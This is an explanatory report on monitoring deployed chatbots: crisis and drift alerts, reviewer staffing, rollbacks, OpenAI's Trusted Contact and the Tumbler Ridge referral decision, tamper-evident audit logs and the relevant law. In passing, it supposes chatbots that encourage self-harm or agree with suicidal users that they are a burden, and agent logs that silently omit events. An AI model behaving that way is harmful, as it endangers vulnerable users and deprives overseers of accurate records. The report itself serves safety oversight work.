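Of the three causes, the length limits have the strongest evidence, because Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. Anthropic also says the limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so they might have been harmless in another prompt. For the bug, engineers found a mechanism in the code that explains the forgetfulness, though finding and confirming it took over a week. Anthropic later tested its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug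 when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. The evidence for the reasoning setting is mainly users' complaints and the known trade-off, since Anthropic published no measurements from before and after the reversal.

A single alert reason would have caused mistakes whichever one Anthropic chose. If the alert had said "Model got worse", engineers would have checked the weights, which had not changed. "Reasoning reduced" would have been right for many users in March, but anyone who closed that alert after the reversal on 7 April would have left the bug running for three more days. The new complaints after 16 April would have looked like the old fault returning. Separate alerts for each symptom, broken down by model, software version and idle time, would have made the bug easier to isolate.

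Outside evidence supports Anthropic's account of the symptoms better than its account of the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. That fits Anthropic's account but can't show how much each of the three changes contributed. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the length limits stayed in the prompt after the reversal. The user's workaround improved the output, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround countered five supposed faults at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

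The faults described in Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem were in the servers, whereas those of 2026 were in the software around the model and did not affect the API. An endpoint test could therefore have detected the earlier faults but not the later ones. The 2025 case also shows that a change made on the day complaints jump may not be the original cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of a routine change to how the system distributed requests. That change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but the routing error dated from 5 August, so reversing the later change would have reduced the harm without ending it.

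Another 2025 fault had been present for months, but a workaround hid it until engineers removed that workaround in August. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the August code on that model as a precaution. This was sensible, because an operator can act on a suspected cause without recording it as confirmed.

### Whether to use only interpretable detectors

An operator could avoid much of this testing by using only detectors that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted signs. The case for such detectors is strongest where a false reason could do serious harm. When a readable rule triggers an alert, the rule is the reason, and the person affected can dispute it. Arunkumar V similarly concludes that explanations of eligibility decisions should come from the decision rules.

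The main objection to readable detectors is that they may miss more cases. A fixed list of phrases would have missed the private code of shapes and colours that one Ash user invented. If a readable detector found 60% of the example chatbot's 1,500 users in crisis each week and an opaque one found 90%, the readable one would miss 450 more people each week. The gap could be much smaller, so an operator should measure it before giving up a readable detector.

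Defenders of opaque detectors add that outsiders can check them with deletions, swaps and blind reviews. Readable models can also help with these checks. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses simple linear classifiers, which give each word a visible weight, to check the evidence in a language model's explanations, and finds systematic differences between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. But outside checks cover only the alerts someone tests. If 95% of sampled reasons pass, about one in twenty of the untested reasons is probably wrong, and nobody knows which. Readable rules have a similar weakness when their inputs, such as "stated plan", come from opaque classifiers.

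Whether an opaque detector is acceptable depends on what the alert leads to. It is reasonable for offering a helpline number or sending a conversation to a reviewer, because missing a crisis usually does more harm than offering unnecessary help. The reviewer can also see whether the user stated a plan, regardless of why the detector fired. Before the operator contacts a relative or closes an account, a person or a readable rule should confirm the reason for the alert from the conversation.

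## Reviewing alerts and deciding what to do

The example chatbot's crisis detector produces 11,335 alerts a week, and there are drift and anomaly alerts as well. The operator has to decide which alerts reviewers should read first, how many reviewers are needed, and what actions each kind of alert can lead to.

### Triage

Triage means sorting alerts by how soon someone needs to look at them. Severity is how bad the outcome could be, urgency is how soon it could happen, and confidence is how likely the alert is to be correct. Severity and urgency should mainly decide the order in which operators read alerts, and confidence should mainly decide what they do after reading them. For example, an operator should read an alert about a 12% chance that someone is planning suicide tonight before one about a near-certain rise in the length of replies, but shouldn't phone the user's family yet on a 12%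 chance.

The deadlines in the table are examples, and each operator would set its own.

| Alert | Possible harm | First look within | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states a suicide plan and a time | One death | 15 minutes | Crisis reviewer on duty |
| Chatbot encourages self-harm in several conversations | Several deaths | 15 minutes | Safety lead on duty |
| Refusals of medical questions rise from 10% to 12% | Many users go without useful answers | Two working days | Engineer for that topic |
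| Replies become 8% longer | Annoyance | One week | Product team |

Each alert needs one named owner, because people who share an alert may each leave it for someone else to handle. If the owner hasn't opened it by the deadline, the software should reassign it.

The software should also merge duplicate alerts. If a user sends five messages that each trigger the crisis detector, one reviewer should get one case with all five attached. But a new message can make an old case more urgent, so it should move the case back up the queue even if a reviewer has already closed it.

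A drift alert can often wait for more data. If the refusal rate has risen from 4% to 4.44%, each day of waiting means about 6,000 extra refusals, but the next 2,000 sampled conversations help show whether the rise is real. With a crisis alert, waiting for more data means waiting for more messages from someone who may be in danger and may stop writing. Some drift alerts are just as urgent. For example, if the chatbot has started agreeing with suicidal users that they are a burden, the operator should not wait a week for a more precise estimate.

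### Staffing the crisis queue

Reviewing 11,335 alerts a week at five minutes each takes about 945 hours. A reviewer who spends 30 hours a week reading alerts can handle 360, so the operator needs at least 32 reviewers.

That number is too low if alerts need a quick response at any hour. About 67 arrive in an average hour, enough work for 5.6 people. The standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and varying review times, gives an average wait of about 11 minutes with six reviewers on duty and about half a minute with eight. Keeping eight on duty around the clock takes 1,344 hours a week, or about 45 people. Even eight would fall behind if evening traffic ran 50% above the average, so more reviewers should be scheduled for the hours when more alerts arrive.

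The two-stage check described earlier can shorten the queue. Suppose the second classifier, which reads flagged users' full histories, keeps 95% of the correct alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

| | First classifier only | With the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for reviewers | 11,335 | about 2,280 |
| Correct alerts | 1,350 | about 1,280 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12% | 56% |
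| Hours of review | 945 | 190 |
| Users in crisis missed, out of 1,500 | 150 | about 220 |

The second classifier saves about 755 hours of review a week but misses about 68 more people. Finding them by reading everything it dismissed would take around 11 hours per person, compared with nine minutes for each person found in the shorter queue.

Using the second classifier to order the queue is safer than using it to delete alerts. Reviewers can read the 2,280 alerts immediately and the others later, as staffing allows. If there aren't enough reviewers to read them all, they should at least read a random 500 of the dismissed alerts each week. This takes about 42 hours and should turn up about four people in crisis. If the sample regularly turns up ten, the second classifier is dismissing too many real crises. Automatic help in the chat needs no reviewer, so everyone the first classifier flags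 should still get it.

### Alert fatigue

With only the first classifier, a reviewer would find one real case about every 40 minutes. People who see mostly false alerts may begin to dismiss real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

The best-known measurements of how people respond to alerts come from hospitals and clinics. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians' acceptance of automated reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit.

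These percentages don't apply to crisis reviewers. Doctors see drug alerts during other work, and many of their overrides are correct because the alert was irrelevant to the patient, whereas a crisis reviewer's whole job is reading alerts. But reviewers probably also grow less attentive when most alerts are false or repeated. An operator can measure this by adding simulated cases written by clinicians to the queue. If reviewers recognise 190 of 200 such cases early in a shift and 170 of 200 late in it, the shifts are too long.

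### Responding to drift

The operator can respond to a drift alert in four main ways, and each has a downside if the operator is wrong.

| Response | Cost if the chatbot was fine | Cost if the change was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for longer | Almost none | Users keep getting bad replies |
| Investigate | An engineer's time | Users keep getting bad replies until the engineer finishes |
| Restrict a feature | Users lose something that worked | The fault continues wherever else it occurs |
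| Restore the previous version | Users lose improvements and repairs | Little, if the new version was the cause |

Let $p$ be the probability that the new version is harmful, $H$ the harm from leaving a harmful version running during the investigation, and $R$ the harm from restoring the old one needlessly. Restoring it is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{R}{R + H}$$

If leaving a harmful version in place ($H$) would be nine times as bad as a needless rollback ($R$), the operator should restore the old version once $p$ passes 10%. For a change in the style of greetings, $H$ might be only a quarter of $R$, so the operator should wait until $p$ passes 80%. Nobody can measure $H$ and $R$ exactly, but even rough values show why unsafe medical advice justifies a rollback on much weaker evidence than a change of tone does.

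An operator can make a quick partial repair before a slower complete one, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before restoring the old version. An operator who is unsure of the cause can also return 1% of users to the old version for a day. For the example chatbot, that gives about 14,000 requests, roughly enough to distinguish a 4% refusal rate from a 5% one. A day-long test is too slow if the fault could get someone killed.

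An old version can have its own faults, such as the outdated instructions that an update restored to Grok in July 2025. The operator should therefore run the probes on the old version with the current tools before restoring it, and again afterwards to check that the rollback worked.

### Help in the chat and Trusted Contact

In a crisis, the least intrusive response is to offer help within the conversation. ChatGPT may show a small message such as "Help is available", according to an OpenAI help page. The crisis lines it recommends are independent, and OpenAI does not monitor what callers tell them. This protects callers, but it also prevents OpenAI from learning from the crisis lines whether a referral worked.

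The next step is to tell someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that the company began rolling out on 7 May 2026. An adult user nominates one other adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, and OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief message by email, text or in-app notification.

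The trusted contact learns only that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and gets no transcript. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to these reviewers only if the user receives a warning, and the feature is not a substitute for emergency services. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, and to call emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

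The warning gives users a chance to reach out first, and it means nobody contacts a friend without the user's knowledge. It could also lead someone to stop writing.

Few people may know Trusted Contact exists. In September 2026, NPR checked how easily users could find it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked the voice version of ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT first replied that she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only when challenged. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who show signs of suicidal thoughts while typing. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

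NPR's check was small and informal, but sign-up is where an opt-in feature needs to appear. If 5% of the example chatbot's users had a trusted contact, and users in crisis were as likely as others to have one, the operator could notify someone for only about 68 of the 1,350 people it detects each week. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked for an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up when a chatbot suggests it. She wanted research on the feature's effects before believing that it saves lives.

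### Notice to parents

ChatGPT can notify a parent whose account is linked to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this as a rare step, taken when both the software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The parent gets an email, text or push notification with only the information needed to keep the teenager safe.

Here too, nobody gets a message unless the family has set the feature up. When OpenAI announced its plans, Axios doubted in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) that teenagers would agree to link their accounts. A parent, unlike a trusted contact, may not be someone the teenager chose to tell. The parent may also be part of the problem, and the reviewer should check for signs of this before sending a notice.

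The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI that summer. They allege that ChatGPT was aware of four earlier attempts, according to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). They also claim that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages. OpenAI disputes the suit. Both claims could be true without anyone at OpenAI having known, because a conversation can mention four attempts, and a classifier can give each message a high score, without any alert reaching a reviewer. An operator should check that every serious flag becomes a task assigned to a specific person.

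OpenAI has since introduced the notices to parents, and in August 2025 it said it was adjusting the thresholds at which its classifiers block content. Neither change establishes what happened in Raine's case.

### Police referral and the Tumbler Ridge attack

OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A missed referral can lead to deaths, but the company told Global News that over-enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for example if officers arrive unannounced (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026).

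On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people at her home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). The company did not refer the account because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

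*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (Castanet, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the shooter's messages described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral.

Lawsuits by victims and their families allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it, according to *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026). The suits also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. British Columbia's suit also alleges that the reviewers had found a credible risk, according to *British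 Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If the reviewers applied the threshold correctly, it was too high for this case. If they recommended a referral and executives overruled them, a lower threshold might have changed nothing, and OpenAI should change who makes the decision. The chat logs could help show how serious the evidence was in June 2025, and Global News reports that a court has rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep them secret. Internal records would be better evidence of who decided.

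She kept using ChatGPT after the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes repeated conversations about firearms between June 2025 and February 2026, several of them months after the ban. O'Leary wrote that a system for finding repeat offenders was already in place, but did not say whether the second account had triggered alerts. An operator who bans someone for possible violence has to keep looking for new accounts, because a ban closes one account but doesn't make the person less dangerous.

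No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report about gun violence might have added something important to what they knew, or it might have led to one more visit with no result.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the detection thresholds. Evan Solomon, the minister, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, wanted one national threshold for all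 AI companies, as Fortune reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). A shared threshold would be easier to enforce, but a badly set one would lead every company to make the same mistake.

### Recording a decision not to act

OpenAI's April 2026 description of its review process lists dismissal as a possible outcome. Like an alert, a dismissal needs a reason code and evidence. An invented record for a case of possible violence might read: "No referral under threshold version 3. Credible: disputed, two of five reviewers said yes. Imminent: no, because the user gave no date or target. Decided by the head of investigations. Account banned. Search for new accounts weekly for a year."

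Such a record would settle later disputes about who overruled whom. It would also make old cases searchable when the criteria change. In a letter written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary said OpenAI had worked with experts on new criteria "several months ago", so the company may have relaxed them before February. If it did, a search for past cases that had failed only the imminence criterion could have brought the June account back to a reviewer. An operator who lowers a threshold should always apply the new one to recently closed cases.

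### Using outcomes to adjust thresholds

Reviewers' verdicts show how many alerts were correct. To decide whether to lower a threshold, the operator should look only at the alerts that the change would add. Suppose lowering the crisis threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 adds 2,000 alerts a week, and reviewers confirm 40 of them. Reviewing the added alerts takes 167 hours, or about four hours for each additional person found, which many operators would accept. The average for all alerts would understate this time because it includes the easy cases above 0.80.

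Reviewers' verdicts on alerts don't cover cases the detector missed, and training on those verdicts can make the detector worse. If tired reviewers dismiss real cases and the operator trains the next classifier on those decisions, the classifier will learn to dismiss similar cases. A second person should therefore check a sample of dismissals before the operator uses them for training.

It is harder to learn what happened to the person. A trusted contact could report whether the notice helped, and police could report what they found, but most cases will have no known outcome. A death after a dismissed alert calls for an immediate review, but one case can't show where the threshold should be. The operator also needs to know how many similar conversations ended without violence, and how many families the police would have visited under a lower threshold. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page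 reports 28 emergency requests for user data from governments between January and June 2026. This figure covers only requests made to OpenAI, so it doesn't measure how often the company itself contacted the police, or how often it was right to do so.

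## Auditing the monitoring system

An operator's account of its alerts and dismissals is more convincing if someone who did not build the system can check it. This auditor should be able to pick any alert, retrieve the data and detector version behind it, rerun the rule, get the same reason, and see who made each decision about it.

### Reproducing an alert

Suppose the auditor picks the pharmacy's August refusal alert. The auditor finds the judge model's version and the 20,000 stored labels in the record, counts 1,200 refusals (6.0%), and compares that rate with August's 5.5% threshold. This reproduces the reason recorded for the alert. The log should also show who owned the alert, what they decided and when.

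Relabeling the conversations with the judge model is a different test. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes how X stores the labels that Grok gives to posts, and warns that an auditor who reruns the model may get different ones. *MARS* (2026), a study of malware detection, also distinguishes between recalculating a score from stored inputs and calling the model again. If the judge had labeled 1,104 conversations in August's sample as refusals (5.52%), a second run might label only 1,090 (5.45%), too few to trigger an alert. The rule would still have worked correctly in August. The auditor should therefore check the rule against the stored labels, and relabel a sample to see how stable the judge is.

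To reconstruct a past decision, the auditor also needs the policy that applied at the time, because running old inputs through current software tests only the current software (*VeriWeave Govern*, 2026).

Records need to be organized as well as saved. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) asked a language model to find specific evidence in the records of 44 runs by AI agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were linked and sorted by stage of work, the model found all the evidence and every decision could be replayed. When the same files were unsorted, it found 43% of the evidence and no decision could be replayed. A person with more time might have done better with the unsorted files, but would face the same problem.

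*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging human decisions alongside technical events. Each approval or exception gets an entry with the person responsible, their reason and its scope. This matters for monitoring because a manager can empty a crowded crisis queue by raising the alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 for a night. Without an entry for that decision, an auditor would see only that there were few alerts that night.

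### Hash chains

An append-only log lets software add entries but not change or delete them. A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes that someone makes anyway. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and changing even one character of the text gives a different string. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_k = H(e_k, h_{k-1})$$

Here $e_k$ is the text of entry $k$ and $H$ is the hash function. Ojewale and colleagues' software uses the common function SHA-256 for $H$. The first entry has no previous hash, so the software uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

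| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | REF-02 raised, refusal rate 6.0% | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Alert assigned to the topic engineer | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Engineer closes the alert | b204 | 91fa |

If someone changes 6.0% to 5.4% in entry 1, its hash changes to, say, 03d8. Entry 2 still contains the original hash, 7c1e, so the auditor's software finds the mismatch when it recalculates the chain.

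With a chain alone, this check can't confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, although Ojewale and colleagues say it does. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that no later entry protects the last one, so someone could delete entry 3 and leave a valid chain of two. *AuditWeave* (2026) notes that anyone who controls the storage could change entry 1 and then recalculate every later hash.

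The remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the operator's control. If the auditor receives 91fa on Friday night, nobody can later change or remove the first three entries unnoticed. Entries written after Friday's copy remain unprotected until the auditor receives the next one, so hourly copies are better than weekly ones.

### Entries that are false or missing

A valid chain doesn't show that its entries were true when written. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about records anchored in a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. If a reviewer closes a case unread and the software records it as "reviewed", the chain preserves the false entry.

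A check that uses only the log can't show that the log is complete. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two nights. On one, a detector raises three alerts and logs them all. On the other, it raises four but logs only the same three. The two logs are identical, so no such check can tell the nights apart.

The auditor therefore needs a record that someone else writes. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents, and in all of them, only the software running the agent wrote the record. The best reader it tested noticed only half of the alterations to the records. In the same work, Zhao and colleagues report that a hash chain over the software's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and inventions, while a separate log caught all 28. The test was small and involved agents, but the same logic applies to a chatbot's monitor.

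For the example chatbot, the provider's bill could be the other record. If the bill shows 10 million requests in a week and the monitor's log shows 9.7 million, the monitor missed 300,000. The auditor should also look for log entries that match no request on the bill, since these may be duplicates or fabricated.

Zhao and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would settle a claim. "A person reviews every crisis alert within 15 minutes" is too vague to check. A checkable version would name the alert code, the month, the version of the response policy, the logs to compare and who writes each log. One proven late review would disprove the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the logs include every alert and that a person reviewed each one in time. If the operator has lost one night's log and the rest show no late review, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor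 reports the lost log as a separate fault. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method. Even with complete logs, an auditor can tell only whether a reviewer opened a case in time, not whether they understood it.

### Estimating missed cases

Logs contain little about people the detector failed to flag, so someone has to read a sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose clinicians read the week's conversations of 3,000 random unflagged users and find nobody in crisis. If the true rate of crisis among unflagged users is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 0.1%. The sample is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 missed people a week among a million users. The example detector finds 1,350 people a week, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from under 60% to 100%.

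Sampling more heavily near the threshold finds more cases for the same reading time. Suppose 10,000 unflagged users scored between 0.50 and the threshold of 0.80, and about 979,000 scored lower. The clinicians read 1,000 from the first group and 2,000 from the second. To estimate the total, each case they find counts as the number of users it represents:

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Here $\hat{M}$ is the estimated number of missed cases and $\pi_i$ is the chance that user $i$ was in the sample. For users near the threshold, that chance is one in ten. If the clinicians find 12 cases among these users and none among the low scorers, they estimate 120 missed cases, with a 95% interval of about 60 to 210 for the group near the threshold.

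A plain random sample of 3,000 would probably have found one case or none. The weighted sample, however, provides less information about low scorers. The clinicians found no cases among 2,000 of them, but they can't rule out nearly 1,500 missed people in that group, and a single case would have added about 490 to the estimate. Any missed cases would be the ones the detector is worst at recognizing, such as users who write in coded language. A detector that works differently, perhaps by reading whole histories, can help the clinicians choose which low scorers to review, as long as they also keep a random sample.

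Planted cases let auditors test the detector without reading anyone's private messages. If clinicians write 200 crisis conversations and the detector flags 180, its sensitivity to such conversations is 90%, give or take four points. Real users may write in ways the clinicians didn't imagine, so planted cases can't replace the sample.

### Checking that the monitor is still running

A monitor that has stopped working produces no alerts, which can look like good news. The example detector raises about 67 alerts an hour, so an hour without any almost certainly means a fault. A code that averages one alert a week will have no alerts in 37% of weeks by chance, so the operator needs another test for it.

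A test account can send a message every ten minutes that should always raise an alert. A program on separate servers checks that the alert reaches the reviewers' queue and calls an engineer if it doesn't. The message should follow the same route as a real user's, because the detector may be working while the connection to the queue is broken. Each language and each way of using the chatbot, including voice, needs its own test messages. The detector must not be able to tell them from real messages, but the queue software must, so that nobody counts them as real cases or calls an ambulance.

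### When an audit stops applying

Even a careful audit describes the system only as it was when the audit was done. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long audit results hold when an outside provider runs the model. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying the founder's name and university. The three rounds of testing, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, used 248,400 requests in total.

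The paper distinguishes two ways an audit can expire. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider retires the model or reassigns its name to a different one. Either can cause behavioural drift.

All 16 runs favoured founders from elite universities, but the details changed. For GPT-4.1, called by the same dated model name each time, the advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations in a year and was 0.38 five weeks later. Tested together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. The answers can't show whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed how it ran.

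The other three models from 2025 were no longer available through the same route a year later. With DeepSeek's successor, the elite advantage among founders who received money fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the old measurement of amounts would have reported a misleading improvement.

Facchini also read the providers' documents and found that they promised zero to six months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral each once gave three months' notice when their general policy was six, though OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. No contract guaranteed a stable model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. It announced the change in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

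The evidence is limited because Facchini developed the theory after the first two rounds of data, coded the documents with help from a language model but no other person, and tested only investment decisions. Still, the results are a good reason to do as the paper recommends and repeat audits when something changes rather than once a year. New York City, for comparison, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

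The triggers for auditing a crisis detector should include a new detector model, threshold or language, a retirement notice, and an alarm from an endpoint test. The operator can first rerun the planted cases and order a full audit if the results differ. A yearly audit is still worthwhile because these triggers will miss some changes.

### Duties under EU and US state law

The table lists the main legal duties that bear on monitoring a chatbot. The US entries describe the laws as enacted in 2025.

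| Law | Chatbots or models covered | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 72 and 73 | High-risk uses | Log events, monitor after release, report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The most powerful general-purpose models | Record and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Maintain and publish a crisis protocol, report yearly | 1 January 2026, reports from 1 July 2027 |
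| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | AI companions | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | 5 November 2025 |

The EU's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties now start in 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and in 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

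A chatbot that screens job applicants would fall under the earlier date, and one sold as a medical device could fall under the later one. A general-purpose or companion chatbot is usually not high-risk, even if many users tell it about suicidal thoughts. The Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including providers outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

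Where the high-risk rules apply, the company must keep its logs for at least six months. It must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Companies running ordinary chatbots have had fewer duties so far. The law firm Cobalt points out that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the delay. These rules include a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but no duty to keep logs or detect crises.

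California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts those used only for customer service, so the pharmacy's chatbot would probably be exempt, while the general-purpose one might not be. New York's definition is narrower, covering only systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. New York can fine operators up to $15,000 a day, but its law requires no yearly report.

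California requires the operator to report each year on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals shown to users. If the example chatbot shows a referral to each of the 11,335 users it flags every week, the operator will report about 590,000 a year, of which about 12% will have gone to people in crisis. A detector with fewer false alarms would produce a much lower count, but so would one that missed most real cases, so the state can't use the count to judge which chatbot is safer. To make that comparison possible, the operator would also have to publish the share of referrals that were correct and an estimate of missed cases.

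None of these laws requires a named reason for each alert. The closest rule is Article 86 of the AI Act, which lets people ask for an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. It covers the decision about the person, not the internal alert that may have led to it. Zhao and colleagues note that the Act's logging rule doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A draft internet standard for agent logs would fill in some of the detail, but *AUDITA* (2026) points out that it provides for only one writer, so such logs could still omit events without anyone noticing.

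### Keeping evidence about intimate conversations

An auditor has to read the conversation to judge whether a reviewer was right to dismiss a crisis alert. But the user has a strong reason to want the operator to delete it, because a leak could expose their suicidal thoughts to an employer or a violent partner. That risk lasts as long as the operator keeps the text.

A partial solution is to keep different records for different lengths of time. The operator might keep messages for 90 days, and scores, reason codes and decisions for three years. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) leaves the original prompts and answers out of its public files, so other researchers can recheck the counts and calculations but can't replay the exchanges. Similarly, after the messages were deleted, an auditor could check that a score of 0.91 passed a threshold of 0.80, but not whether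 the user had stated a plan.

If the operator deletes messages after 90 days, auditors who review conversations once a year can read only the last quarter's. Auditing a sample every month covers the whole year without keeping any messages longer. If there is a death or a lawsuit, the operator can suspend deletion for the conversations involved, and should record who approved the suspension and when it ends.

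An operator can delete messages and keep the chain in an append-only log valid if the log stores only hashes of the messages. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that by default stores only hashes of its prompts and answers. While the messages exist, the auditor can use the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered them. However, a short message is easy to guess from an ordinary hash, because anyone can hash "I want to die" and look for a match. The operator should add a secret key to the calculation, store the key separately and destroy it when the messages expire.

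Removing names and places helps, but someone who knows the user may still recognise the story, so access must be limited even for redacted text. An auditor could read sampled cases on the operator's computers without being able to copy them, while the log records every case they open. The sample of unflagged users needs the same protections, since nearly all of the 3,000 people in it gave the operator no reason to read their messages.

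### Explanations and reviewers' trust

A named reason lets an auditor check an alert, but it may not help the reviewer make a better decision. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

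Clinicians are vulnerable to the same problem. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image-based explanations did little to help them notice that the AI was wrong. Their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

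*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A fluent paragraph about why a user is in danger could similarly make a reviewer more confident in an alert without helping them judge whether it is correct.

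Other experiments are more encouraging. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made the answer much easier to check. This favours alerts that link to messages 14 and 17 over alerts that give a long argument, because the reviewer can read two messages in seconds. The reviewer still needs the surrounding conversation, in case the user says in message 16 that they are writing a play.

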